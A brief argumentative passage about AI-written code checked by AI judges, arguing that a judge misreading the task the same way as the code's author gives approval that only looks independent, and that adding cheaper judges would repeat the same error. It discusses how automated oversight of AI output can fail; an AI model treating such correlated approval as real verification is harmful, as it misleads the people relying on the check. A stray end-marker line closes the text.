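The pessimistic argument is that developers will use better models to write harder code, for which reliable tests are scarce and few people can check the result. If the judge misinterprets the task in the same way as the code's author, its approval will look like independent confirmation. Lower prices would not solve this, because extra judges that misinterpret the task in the same way would approve the same bug.
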